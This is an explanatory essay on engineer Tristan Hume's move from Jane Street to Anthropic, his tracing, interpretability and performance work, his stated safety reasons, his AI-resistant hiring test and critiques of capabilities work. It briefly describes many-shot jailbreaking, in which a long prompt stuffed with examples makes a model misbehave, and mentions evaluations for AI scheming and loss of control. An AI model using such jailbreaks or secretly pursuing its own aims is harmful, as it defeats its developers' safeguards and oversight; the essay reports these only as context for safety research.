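# Tristan Hume's stated reasons for working on AI safety after Jane Street

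## Hume's move from Jane Street to Anthropic and the public record of his reasons

Tristan Hume is a software engineer who leads performance work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Until January 2022 he wrote software for Jane Street, a trading firm. He has since described making Anthropic's programs run faster as a contribution to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. That claim is disputable because the same work also helps the company build stronger models.

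According to Hume's résumé, he interned at Jane Street from 12 September to 16 December 2016 and returned as a developer on 12 August 2019, after finishing a computer science degree at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The résumé gives 28 January 2022 as his last day at Jane Street and 7 February as his first at Anthropic. Only ten days separated the two jobs, so he had almost certainly decided to join Anthropic while still at Jane Street. There is no known statement from 2021 or 2022 in which he explains why he left.

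### What he built at Jane Street

Performance engineering means making programs run faster or on less hardware. Many of Jane Street's trading programs spend nearly all their time waiting for a message from the network, and then have to respond in far less than 250 microseconds (millionths of a second). The usual tool for finding slow code, a sampling profiler, checks what a program is doing about once every 250 microseconds and adds up the results, so it is unlikely to catch the important code even once.

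Hume's answer was magic-trace, a tool that shows every function call a program made just before an event of interest. He described it in *Magic-trace* (2022), a post on Jane Street's technical blog. The tool uses Intel Processor Trace, a feature of some Intel chips that records a program's path through its instructions, with timing accurate to about 30 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The record is compact because the chip stores a single bit where the program could have gone one of two ways, and software works out the rest later by following the program's instructions.

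The chip produces about a gigabyte of data every second, so magic-trace lets it overwrite old data in a loop. When the program calls a function that the engineer has picked, magic-trace saves the last 10 milliseconds or so, rebuilds the sequence of calls and draws them on a timeline. To investigate a rare delay, an engineer can pick a function that runs only after something has taken too long, attach magic-trace to the live system and wait. Hume spent a day looking for a way to trigger the snapshot without altering the program. He found one in hardware breakpoints, which make the processor raise a signal when it reaches a chosen memory address. Tracing slowed the Jane Street programs he measured by less than 10%.

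He built the first version with an intern, Chris Lambert, in the summer of 2021. After about a month of use inside the firm, the tool had helped explain a 100-nanosecond slowdown in a trading system, caused by how the compiler had treated one function call. In another case, a loop was spending seconds on a collection with far more items than expected.

Little of this is specific to finance. Magic-trace works on programs in C++ or Rust as well as in OCaml, the language Jane Street uses. Hume met a similar problem in his next job, at Anthropic, where some network messages were occasionally very slow to go out. As Hume (2023) recounted in *All my favorite tracing tools*, he recorded every packet, a million a second, kept only those from around the time of a slow message, and examined them in the same timeline viewer that magic-trace uses. He had used the same approach at Jane Street, with different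 software, to record everything with little overhead and keep only the relevant moments.

In *Production Twitter on One Machine*, a January 2023 post on his site, Hume estimated how much of Twitter a single powerful computer could run. His laptop prototype assembled users' timelines at about 35 times the rate he calculated for Twitter's average load. He wrote that he thinks about scale this way because he "used to work for a trading company", where one machine commonly handles millions of requests a second.

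### Anthropic and his two roles there

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others. When Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) interviewed Daniela Amodei, the company's president, the hosts introduced Anthropic as both an AI safety company and one of the leading companies at the AI frontier. A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The balance between research and business was different at the start. In an early podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the host described a plan to make progress through research and to create commercial value "down the road".

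Much of the company's safety research concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. One difficulty is that a language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model performs well, rather than from code that someone writes line by line. The settings alone don't show why the model behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. If it succeeds, developers could check how a model reaches an answer as well as whether the answer looks right.

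Hume moved to San Francisco and joined Chris Olah's team at Anthropic to do this research on large language models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open up neural networks and understand all their parts. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared the networks to an alien organism with remarkable abilities that had landed on Earth, and said everyone would be rushing to understand such an organism.

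Hume was interested in AI before he moved to Anthropic. In 2018, as an intern at the self-driving car company Cruise, he built a system for training models and designed a model that detected flares from rain on camera lenses. The next year he experimented with running GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a laptop, for possible use in a friend's code-completion tool. This history makes his change of industry seem less abrupt, though it does not explain the timing.

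By late 2023 he had changed jobs within the company and was leading performance optimization. At an AI company, that mainly means improving the programs that train and run models on accelerators, which are chips built for neural network arithmetic, such as GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. An engineer decides how to split a model's calculations across many machines, and then across the parts of each chip. On many accelerators, the programmer also has to manage moving data in and out of a small, fast memory, which an ordinary processor does automatically. Each chip can carry out several operations at once, but only if the program arranges its instructions to keep all the units busy. Doing this work well lets the company do more training on the same hardware.

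In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), an article for Anthropic's engineering blog, Hume recalled that in November 2023 the company was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had secured new clusters of chips, but did not have enough performance engineers for them. A month later he put the number of specialists at about five.

It is unclear exactly when Hume switched from interpretability to performance work. In the January 2023 post he mentioned working every day with very fast networks, and generally with much larger models than the one in his example, but did not name his team. His public profiles are inconsistent. His résumé page still lists his work at Anthropic as "language model interpretability research and tools", and his profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, also lists interpretability. His homepage describes him as running a performance optimization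 team, as does a 2026 list of possible grantmakers, *Who we'd like as regrantors*. Most likely, he never updated the older pages. But anyone who reads his December 2023 reasons alongside the résumé could easily mistake his explanation of why he does performance work for reasons to do interpretability research.

### What he wanted from a job in 2017

Hume (2017) described what he had come to value at work in *Things I've Learned Doing Internships*, nearly five years before he joined Anthropic. He was still a student, had done seven internships, and thought he used to overrate interesting tasks. At the e-commerce company Shopify, he had redesigned a web form and loved the job because the manager, team, tools and culture were all excellent. He then built a hands-free computer mouse that tracked his eyes and head in a university laboratory. He enjoyed this project less, even though he had chosen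 it himself, because much of the work turned out to be the same plumbing and debugging, and he was doing it alone.

He concluded that an interesting task should help decide between two good jobs but should not outweigh everything else. He had seen people accept worse pay, colleagues and locations for the chance to work on something like compilers for machine learning. By December 2023 he was planning compiler-style optimization for machine learning at Anthropic. His objection was to ignoring the rest of the job, and he has not said how he compared other aspects of the two jobs in 2022, so this work does not show that he went against his own view.

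In the 2017 post, Hume praised Jane Street's interviews, which used two interviewers at a time and questions that staff had tested beforehand. He also liked how much the firm left to its employees' judgement, since most people's job was to do what was best for the company, by coding or by trading. As a student, he made it a rule never to repeat an internship so that he could see as many workplaces as possible. He expected to return to his favourite past employer after graduating, unless he found a new path he was confident was better. His return to Jane Street in 2019 fits that plan. The move to Anthropic could fit the exception, but he has not described it in those terms.

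He did not list a job's effect on the world among his criteria in the post. The post was about what makes a job enjoyable, so the omission is only weak evidence that he did not care about this. Still, by December 2023 he was giving a kind of reason for his work that he had not given in 2017.

### Where he has explained himself

Besides the internship post, Hume's known public statements fall into six groups that differ a good deal in what they can show about his motives.

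- Posts for Jane Street, October 2019 and January 2022. Jane Street dates the magic-trace post to 11 January 2022, 17 days before he left. It ends with an invitation to apply to the firm. An employer's blog is no place to announce a departure, so his silence there reveals nothing about his thinking.
- The Twitter post of January 2023, and his replies to readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He said where his engineering habits came from, and in the replies he defended his estimates on matters such as spam filtering and advertising. He did not say why he had left trading.
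- Grant explanations on Manifund. Hume was one of its regrantors, people to whom a funder gives a budget to award to projects of their own choosing, and at least some of his grants date from August to December 2023, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund publishes each regrantor's written reasons. These are good evidence of which safety work he thinks deserves money, because a real decision went with the words, although the money came from donors.
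- A Twitter post of November 2023 asking performance engineers to get in touch. The only account of it is his own, in the 2026 article, where he recalled that it brought in more promising candidates than the team could interview in the usual way.
- The post on tracing tools, December 2023. At the end of a long technical catalogue he advertised jobs on his team, and there he gave his fullest known explanation, which rests on the speed of AI progress and on where his own skills are most useful.
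- The article for Anthropic's engineering blog, published in January 2026. He explained how he redesigned a hiring test as Claude models learned to pass it. It is useful for his view of what human engineers can still contribute, and he did not discuss his motives in it.

Hume's December 2023 explanation needs the most careful reading because so much depends on it. He was writing to attract applicants, so he had good reason to choose the considerations most likely to appeal to them, and he offered them fun as well as purpose. This doesn't make the explanation insincere. He published it on his own site and wrote in the first person about his own choice of work, when a plain list of vacancies would have been enough to recruit people. But a job advertisement is an unlikely place to express doubts, so their absence isn't evidence that he had none.

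It also can't substitute for an account of why he left Jane Street, because Hume wrote it 22 months after joining Anthropic, about his second role there. By then, the company had changed from a young research venture into one with, by his figure, about $6 billion in recent funding commitments, much of it going into computing power. He may have held the same views when he decided to leave in early 2022, but he has not said so in any known statement.

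## His reasons: fast AI progress and the best use of his skills

Hume's December 2023 explanation takes up only a few sentences at the end of *All my favorite tracing tools*. He reasoned in five steps:

1. AI is "still missing a lot", but it is improving incredibly fast.
2. He could not rule out that AI would be "as good as us at nearly all jobs" within ten years.
3. That would be "the biggest event in history".
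4. Anthropic has unusually many people who joined because they care about making this go well. Hume also thinks it has the world's best teams in alignment, interpretability and AI policy.
5. Performance work is the best way for him to use his comparative advantage to help them succeed, "in the event it keeps up this pace".

Hume wrote that he found it hard to say AI wouldn't do nearly all jobs by 2033, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it would. He based his conclusion on the possibility that progress would continue at the same speed. This makes his argument easier to accept, because a reader can doubt that such AI is coming and still agree that someone should prepare for it.

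Someone choosing a career still has to estimate how likely an event is, just as a fire insurer does. Many enormous events are hard to rule out over ten years, and nobody can work on all of them. Hume presumably thought this one reasonably likely, but he did not say how likely. In his closing invitation to applicants, he said he thought AI would be "the most important technology of this decade". He sounds surer there, but he was claiming much less, because a technology could be the most important of its decade without taking over most people's jobs.

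He also didn't describe what could stop AI from "going well for the world", such as criminals misusing it, people losing control of it or mass unemployment. He did have some particular dangers in mind, since earlier that year he had helped to fund tests of whether models can do seriously harmful things. The vagueness was convenient for a job advertisement, because readers worried about unemployment and readers worried about extinction could both agree with him. But those dangers call for different kinds of work, so it is harder to judge from his explanation whether faster programs would help.

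Hume gave no evidence that Anthropic's safety teams were the best in the world. He knew its interpretability team from working on interpretability there, but he could judge rival companies' teams mainly by what they published. The ranking hardly matters for his choice of role, because performance work could be worthwhile at a company whose safety teams were merely good, provided that faster programs helped them. It matters more for his choice of employer, since any company that trains large models can use people who make its programs faster.

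A paragraph earlier in the post, Hume connected fast programs to safety. He wrote that each performance specialist was making an "immense contribution" to giving Anthropic models with "interesting capabilities" for its alignment researchers and policy teams. Faster programs let the company train a more capable model on the same chips for its researchers to study. Some behaviour can't appear in weaker models. For example, researchers can't test whether a model would carry out a harmful long plan if it can't carry out long plans at all. On this account, performance work helps safety research by making models more capable, which is also why critics think it adds to the danger.

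### Comparative advantage

In economics, a person's "comparative advantage" is the task they can do while giving up the least other useful work, which may not be the task they do best. On a hypothetical team of two, an engineer can run 6 interpretability experiments or make 12 speedups to the company's programs in a month, while a colleague can run 4 experiments or make 2 speedups.

| Engineer works on | Colleague works on | Experiments | Speedups |
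|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Experiments | 10 | 0 |
| Experiments | Speedups | 6 | 2 |
| Speedups | Experiments | 4 | 12 |
| Speedups | Speedups | 0 | 14 |

The engineer is better at both tasks. In the time each needs for one speedup, the engineer could run half an experiment and the colleague could run two. The engineer therefore has the comparative advantage in speedups, and the colleague has it in experiments, despite being slower at them.

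The team can use this to decide who should make any speedups it wants. Suppose it wants two. If the colleague spent the whole month on them, the team would run only the engineer's 6 experiments. If the engineer made them instead, it would take a sixth of a month, and the team would still run 9 experiments.

If both people work on experiments, the team gets 10 experiments. If the engineer works on speed instead, the team gets 4 experiments and 12 speedups. This exchanges 6 experiments for 12 speedups, so it is better for safety only if one speedup is worth more to safety than half an experiment. Whether it is worth that much is a value judgement that can't be settled by arithmetic.

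A speedup usually keeps saving computing time after the month is over. If the 12 speedups let the colleague run one extra experiment every month from then on, they would make up for the 6 lost experiments in half a year, and any extra experiments after that would be a gain. If the company instead spent all the savings on a commercial product, and the colleague's work went no faster, safety research would be 6 experiments worse off.

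Hume was well placed to make this judgement about himself because he had done both kinds of work at Anthropic. His skills were also scarce. One more good engineer makes a large difference to a team of about five, and he wrote that almost nobody knew the TPU and Trainium chips. This scarcity shows that his work was valuable to Anthropic. To conclude that it was also valuable to safety, he assumed that what helped the company's models would help its safety teams too.

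It is also unclear which alternatives he had in mind when he called performance work the "best way" to use his comparative advantage. He was explaining why he did that work "here", at Anthropic, so he was most likely comparing it with other jobs at the company, including the interpretability research he had left. He did not compare it with working for a university, a government or an independent safety group.

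### What he has said since

Hume has published no known estimate of when AI might match people at nearly all jobs, or of how likely a catastrophe is. He came closest to discussing timing in his January 2026 article for Anthropic's engineering blog. Claude models had caught up with the strongest applicants on his hiring test. Hume wrote that he didn't want to "give in yet" to the idea that people have an advantage only on tasks longer than a few hours, which suggests he thought he might eventually have to accept it.

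A clearer change came in July 2026, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. His name is on the list of signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, the day the statement came out. The statement then had 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

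The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a "real risk" that AI capabilities would then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

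In 2023, Hume treated the speed of AI progress as something he and his colleagues would have to respond to. By signing, he supported an attempt to give people a way to change that speed and acknowledged a specific danger, loss of control over AI systems. His earlier explanation had not mentioned any specific danger.

Hume's signature on a text other people wrote is weaker evidence of his views than a statement of his own. Seventy signatories left public comments, but Hume did not. The commenters held quite different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

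The wording was compatible with all of them, and some critics disliked it for that reason. Mowshowitz quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity. Soares considered the statement too soft because experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. Hume could have signed it while holding almost any estimate in those ranges.

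The list also gives a rough check on his 2023 claim that Anthropic was unusually full of people who wanted AI to go well. Andrew Trask divided each company's first-day signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced his count. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The difference fits Hume's claim, but signing is probably easier when the chief executive has signed too, and nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed.

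### How his view of the pace has held up

Three of Hume's ten years have now passed, and he was right that progress was incredibly fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that people could by then give Claude a loosely described engineering problem and let it work out the method. In research, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else had specified well.

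Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's pretraining, the stage that produces Claude's base models. In one of the comments that akrolsmir copied, he wrote in July 2026 that models were doing more of the work every month, including optimizing code and designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. Alex Cloud, another Anthropic employee, commented that a year earlier he had written his own code and used Claude for suggestions, but that he now wrote none and gave Claude high-level instructions for testing his ideas.

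Models have also produced new results in mathematics. In mid-2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described a proof found by a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence. The system ran on a non-public Anthropic model. The proof settled a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones.

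Hume's other observation, that AI was "still missing a lot", has become outdated faster. In June 2026, Claude's judgement in choosing goals was still much weaker than people's in both engineering and research, and Anthropic described this as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. That gap is serious, but narrower than the one Hume described in 2023.

All of these examples come from software, research and mathematics. Hume was writing about nearly all jobs, presumably including nursing and plumbing, and a proof about quantum computers is very indirect evidence about those. It is still uncertain whether AI will reach that level by the end of 2033. But Hume's argument required only that nobody could safely dismiss the possibility, and the case for that is considerably stronger now than when he wrote.

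The same progress makes his claim about comparative advantage less secure, because comparative advantage depends on what other people can do, and they now have Claude to help them. Suppose Claude raised the colleague's output in the earlier example from 2 speedups a month to 9, and the other figures stayed the same. The colleague would then give up less than half an experiment for each speedup. The engineer would still be faster at speedups but would have the comparative advantage in experiments, and so should switch to them.

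Nothing would change if Claude helped the engineer just as much, which depends on how much of the work still needs an expert. In January 2026, Hume wrote that Anthropic's performance engineers still had plenty to do, though their work had changed, and that the company needed more of them.

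## What Hume thinks engineers and outside researchers can add

Hume started at Anthropic as a researcher. By June 2022, less than five months after joining, he had co-authored an interpretability paper, *Softmax Linear Units*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the calculation inside a language model's neurons so that more of them would each respond to one recognizable thing. This worked for some neurons but seemed to make others even harder to interpret.

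The cause was probably superposition, in which a network tracks more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in Arabic. A network with only two internal numbers can track three features by giving each one its own direction on a flat surface, like three arrows 120 degrees apart. The two numbers define a point on that surface, and the network reads a feature's strength by measuring how far the point lies along the feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative readings with zero, a standard operation in these networks, gives the right answer. If the first two features are both present, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both look half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together.

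Superposition matters for safety because each neuron takes part in many features, so examining neurons one at a time doesn't clearly show what those features are. A developer who can't list a model's features can't check, for example, whether any of them relates to deceiving people.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in tiny networks built for the purpose. Hume was one of five core research contributors. According to the paper's contribution notes, he brainstormed extensively about ways to solve superposition and pushed Chris Olah, who led the research, on the topic. He was also one of the main people who worked out what superposition meant for safety, and he wrote some sections and helped with the illustrations. Other people ran the experiments described in the notes, so although Hume had come from a programming job, he contributed mainly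 ideas to this paper.

### Interpretability as an engineering problem

The team's most promising solution was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's neuron values into a much longer list of features and then back. It is trained to recover the original values accurately while using only a few features at a time. Hume told outside researchers working on the same method that Anthropic was trying to make it more robust and extend it to real data. In autumn 2023 the team used it to extract understandable features from a very small language model. Hume was one of four people who built and maintained the basic software for that work.

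After this result, the team wrote in an Anthropic job notice, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". The engineering is hard because of the scale. A layer of 10,000 neurons might need an autoencoder with a million features. Connecting every neuron to every feature takes 10 billion adjustable numbers, and translating the features back to neurons takes another 10 billion. A model that large also has to learn from a huge number of examples.

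The notice listed optimizing training across many GPUs as a typical project. Hume was doing similar work on the performance team by then, so he could have used much the same skills without leaving interpretability. He has not said in any known statement why he preferred the performance team.

At first, the evidence supported the claim in the notice. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using. The blogger Strad summarized a discussion in which the team's researchers explained the difficulties. The mathematics was fairly simple, but an autoencoder that used to fit on one GPU now had to be divided among many. Shuffling petabytes of training data also became such a bottleneck that the team redesigned the process.

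An outside researcher came to a similar view of the method in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The researcher thought the autoencoder's design was almost identical to the one used eight months earlier. The main change was an increase from 8 to at least 30 features for each input value. But the researcher doubted that the method could find a particular feature someone was looking for. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature was usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and only its strongest activations fitted the label.

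Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model was computing. More computers can help with the first problem, but the second is a scientific question. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations set out the field's unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

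One of Anthropic's own difficulties was "interference weights", connections between features that arise only because the features share neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called these a central issue for going from explaining a model's behaviour in one example to understanding the model more broadly. Superposition was therefore still causing research problems almost two years after the team had reclassified it as mostly a matter of engineering.

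The team still needs engineers. In 2026, Anthropic advertised jobs in a new group that would give interpretability researchers secure and easy access to its most advanced models. Engineering got the method from a toy model to a commercial one in eight months, which supports Hume's belief that good engineers can speed up safety research, but it couldn't establish whether the researchers had found the right features.

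### From faster programs to safety research

Performance work affects safety less directly. Suppose a company has a cluster of chips for 90 days, and its programs keep them busy with useful arithmetic 30% of the time. If engineers raise this to 45%, the company can do 1.5 times as much training in that time. The arithmetic needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, so the company could increase the size and the amount of text each by about 22%. Larger models trained on more text are usually more capable.

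Alignment researchers can then study the stronger model, and policy staff can use the results to tell governments what to expect. Engineers control only the first part of this process. The company's managers decide how to use the extra computing power and how much access the safety teams get. This leaves open whether a stronger model makes the world safer overall.

Anthropic's finances in late 2023 help explain why Hume thought each specialist contributed so much. If the company spent half of its roughly $6 billion in new funding on computing, and its five or so specialists made its programs 10% faster, the speedup would be worth about $300 million in extra chips, or $60 million per person. These percentages are only illustrative, but five people would struggle to save as much at a company with a small computing budget.

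In *All my favorite tracing tools*, Hume wrote that the team also ran experiments with machine learning researchers to find model designs that learned well and ran efficiently on the hardware. Performance engineers are therefore partly responsible for the kind of model the company trains, as well as the speed of training.

### A hiring test for people new to AI

Hume believed that good programmers could learn this work without a background in AI, and he designed a hiring test on that basis. He spent two weeks on the first version, which Anthropic began using in early 2024. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program that ran slowly on a simulated accelerator, which was written in Python and similar to Google's TPU.

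The program followed many paths through a branching tree of data. Hume avoided neural networks because most performance engineers had never worked on them. The original program did one thing at a time, so candidates could start by dividing the work among the machine's processing cores. They could then apply each instruction to many pieces of data at once, or run several instructions in a single clock cycle. Before that, they had to find a bug, and Hume wanted to see whether they would build their own tools to find it, as he had done at Jane Street. He let candidates use AI because they would use it on the job.

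By January 2026, over 1,000 people had completed the test and dozens of them worked at Anthropic. They included engineers who got its cluster of Trainium chips running and worked on every model release since Claude 3 Opus. Several of the best came straight from undergraduate study. One early candidate scored far above everyone else and, soon after starting, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The program was calculating data positions too large for a 32-bit number to hold.

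This is good evidence that people can do the work without AI experience, but weaker evidence that the test picks the right people, because Hume could not see how well the rejected candidates would have done.

### What the test showed about AI

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher on the test by giving the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all human results within the four-hour limit.

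Hume used Opus 4 to find where the problem became difficult for it, and started a second version from that point. He also cut the limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour sessions were hard to schedule. This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that the machine's memory was too slow for a better score. Most people reached the same conclusion. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and after two hours it had matched the best human result. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

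Hume's hint makes this run less impressive, but Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 in a more rigorous set-up that let the model keep working on its solution. In that test, it beat the best human result within two hours and continued to improve. The scores count the simulated machine's clock cycles, so lower is better.

| Model | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the test set-up | 2,164 |
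| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the test set-up | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the test set-up | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved set-up | 1,363 |

The last result, 1,363 cycles, was 24% lower than the best human result in two hours. The final drop, from 1,487 cycles, came after Anthropic improved the software around the model without changing the model itself. A score like this therefore depends partly on how skilfully people set the model up.

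Hume reported that the fastest human solution was still substantially better than any of Claude's, but that people needed unlimited time to stay ahead. He did not publish the human solution's cycle count. He released the test publicly and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to apply for a job. Anthropic has released stronger models since January 2026, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

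For a third version, Hume first tried a problem based on one of his harder optimizations at Anthropic, rearranging data inside a TPU. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rewriting the whole calculation in a way he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to rule this out, but the model solved that too when it had more time to think. He decided the problem was too familiar, because engineers on many kinds of hardware had struggled with it and Claude could learn from what they had written.

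He then turned to puzzles with a tiny, very odd instruction set, inspired by Zachtronics' programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and his colleagues could still outperform the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, but Hume was sad to have given up the realism of the original test. A strange test gives less information about how useful people will be in ordinary work.

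According to Hume, performance engineers at Anthropic now spend more time on difficult debugging, system design and performance analysis. They also work out how to verify that systems are correct, and they make Claude's code simpler and more elegant. These tasks depend on knowing a large system well, so it is hard to test them fairly in two hours or measure how far ahead of Claude people are at them. Hume's list shows where Anthropic still relied on engineers in early 2026, but it doesn't establish that Claude would do these jobs badly.

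### Apollo Research and MATS

Hume also thought people outside the large companies could do valuable safety research. In 2023 he helped fund Apollo Research, a new London organization that worked on interpretability and evaluations, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm. He thought this area had room for many more people, and he liked that researchers could make progress on it outside a major lab and without huge amounts of computing power. Being in London would let Apollo hire talented people who would have trouble getting an American visa.

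Hume had met two of Apollo Research's founding staff, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, and thought their earlier research had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. There is good evidence for this in Sharkey's case. While at the start-up Conjecture, he and two colleagues hid features in artificial data and showed that a simple sparse autoencoder could recover them almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Anthropic's team later credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on the method when it was only one of several Anthropic was trying. Outsiders could develop the idea cheaply, but applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet took a large company's computers and engineers.

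Apollo Research's work was not especially cheap. It told potential donors that computing was one of its two biggest costs, along with salaries, and estimated that it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year. This is very little next to Anthropic's budget, which is probably the comparison Hume had in mind. Outside evaluators also need access to the models they test. Apollo has since worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, so some of its most useful work depends on the companies' cooperation.

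Hume made the grant jointly with two other regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch. Manifund originally reported it as $310,000, but in 2026 put the total at $335,000. Manifund's list of donations shows a first payment of $310,249, made up of gifts of $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250, and later gifts that raised the total to $339,409. The five largest gifts add up to $334,999, which is probably the source of the $335,000 figure, although one of them seems to have arrived well after the August to December 2023 period that Manifund gave. The list does not name the donors, so Hume's share is unclear.

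Apollo had already raised about $2 million from larger funders, so it would have existed without this grant. It wanted Manifund's money for three specific jobs that nobody else had funded. By 2026 it had grown from eight people to around forty and had built what Manifund calls the first empirical evaluations for scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Manifund gave this account while raising money, and it chose to describe some of its most successful grants. Still, Apollo did go on to do the kind of work Hume had hoped to support.

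Hume also praised MATS, a programme in Berkeley that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In a comment on its fundraising page, he wrote that the people he met at MATS had impressed him. He gave the example of Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research during the programme helped inform the Anthropic team's strategy before he co-founded Apollo.

Around that time, a MATS cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. Donations through Manifund paid for 8.5 extra scholars in winter 2023–24, at about $22,400 each. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each member of staff, so training a new researcher was much cheaper than employing one. The difference the training made is harder to judge, because MATS expected to accept 3–5% of its 1,220 applicants for summer 2024, and many people that good might have gone into safety research anyway.

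## Whether strengthening a frontier lab serves safety

Hume helped fund Apollo Research so that people could work on AI safety outside the big companies, but his own job makes one of those companies stronger. Faster programs improve Anthropic's models directly, but they make the world safer only if alignment researchers learn something important from the better models and developers act on it in time. They also give rivals a stronger competitor to catch. Critics therefore argue that performance work speeds up a race and leaves everyone less time to learn how to control the resulting systems.

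In early 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection to jobs like Hume's on the podcast of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. He strongly opposed taking any role that advances the most powerful models, especially at a leading company. He was not convinced by people who defend such jobs as a way to gain skills for later safety work or to improve a company's culture from the inside.

Other critics point to the history of Anthropic's founders, whom they describe as moderate accelerationists, people who sped up AI while offering safety as the reason. Before leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei and several of the others worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size. The founders argued that somebody would soon build such models anyway, and that getting ahead would give them time to make the models safe. The critics reply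 that Google and the Chinese companies did not invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the founders helped start the race. Joe Carlsmith conceded part of this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explained why he was joining the company. He thought its researchers had played a meaningful role in accelerating AI.

Most of this history predates Hume's arrival. No known critique names him, and he has not answered the objection in any known statement. But some critics ask all of Anthropic's staff to reconsider work that makes its models more capable, and his is among the jobs that best fit that description.

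### The case for joining anyway

Nicholas Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, has given a fuller defence of this kind of work. Like Hume, he began by making the company's models train efficiently and called this his comparative advantage. In a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected the idea that safety and capabilities are separate tracks racing each other. His example was many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to misbehave by filling a very long prompt with examples. Anthropic's safety researchers could study this only because they had models that accepted very long prompts.

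The example also supports the critics' case, because the weakness came with the new ability. Finding it was still valuable if rivals were about to build models with the same weakness, so the argument depends on what rivals would have done.

Joseph also recalled an emergency before the launch of Claude 3 Opus. His team could not staff a critical research project, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team worked on it for two weeks. Joseph took this to mean that the safety researchers also wanted Anthropic at the frontier. They probably did, but they had already chosen to work at a frontier lab, so their agreement is weak evidence that he was right. The project also took them away from safety research.

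A leading company may influence its rivals too. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out tests for dangerous abilities and the precautions required at each level of danger. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed by May 2024. Amodei calls this way of influencing rivals a "race to the top" and thinks it works much better for a company at the frontier. The order of events supports him. But the evaluation group METR had also been promoting such policies, so the other companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

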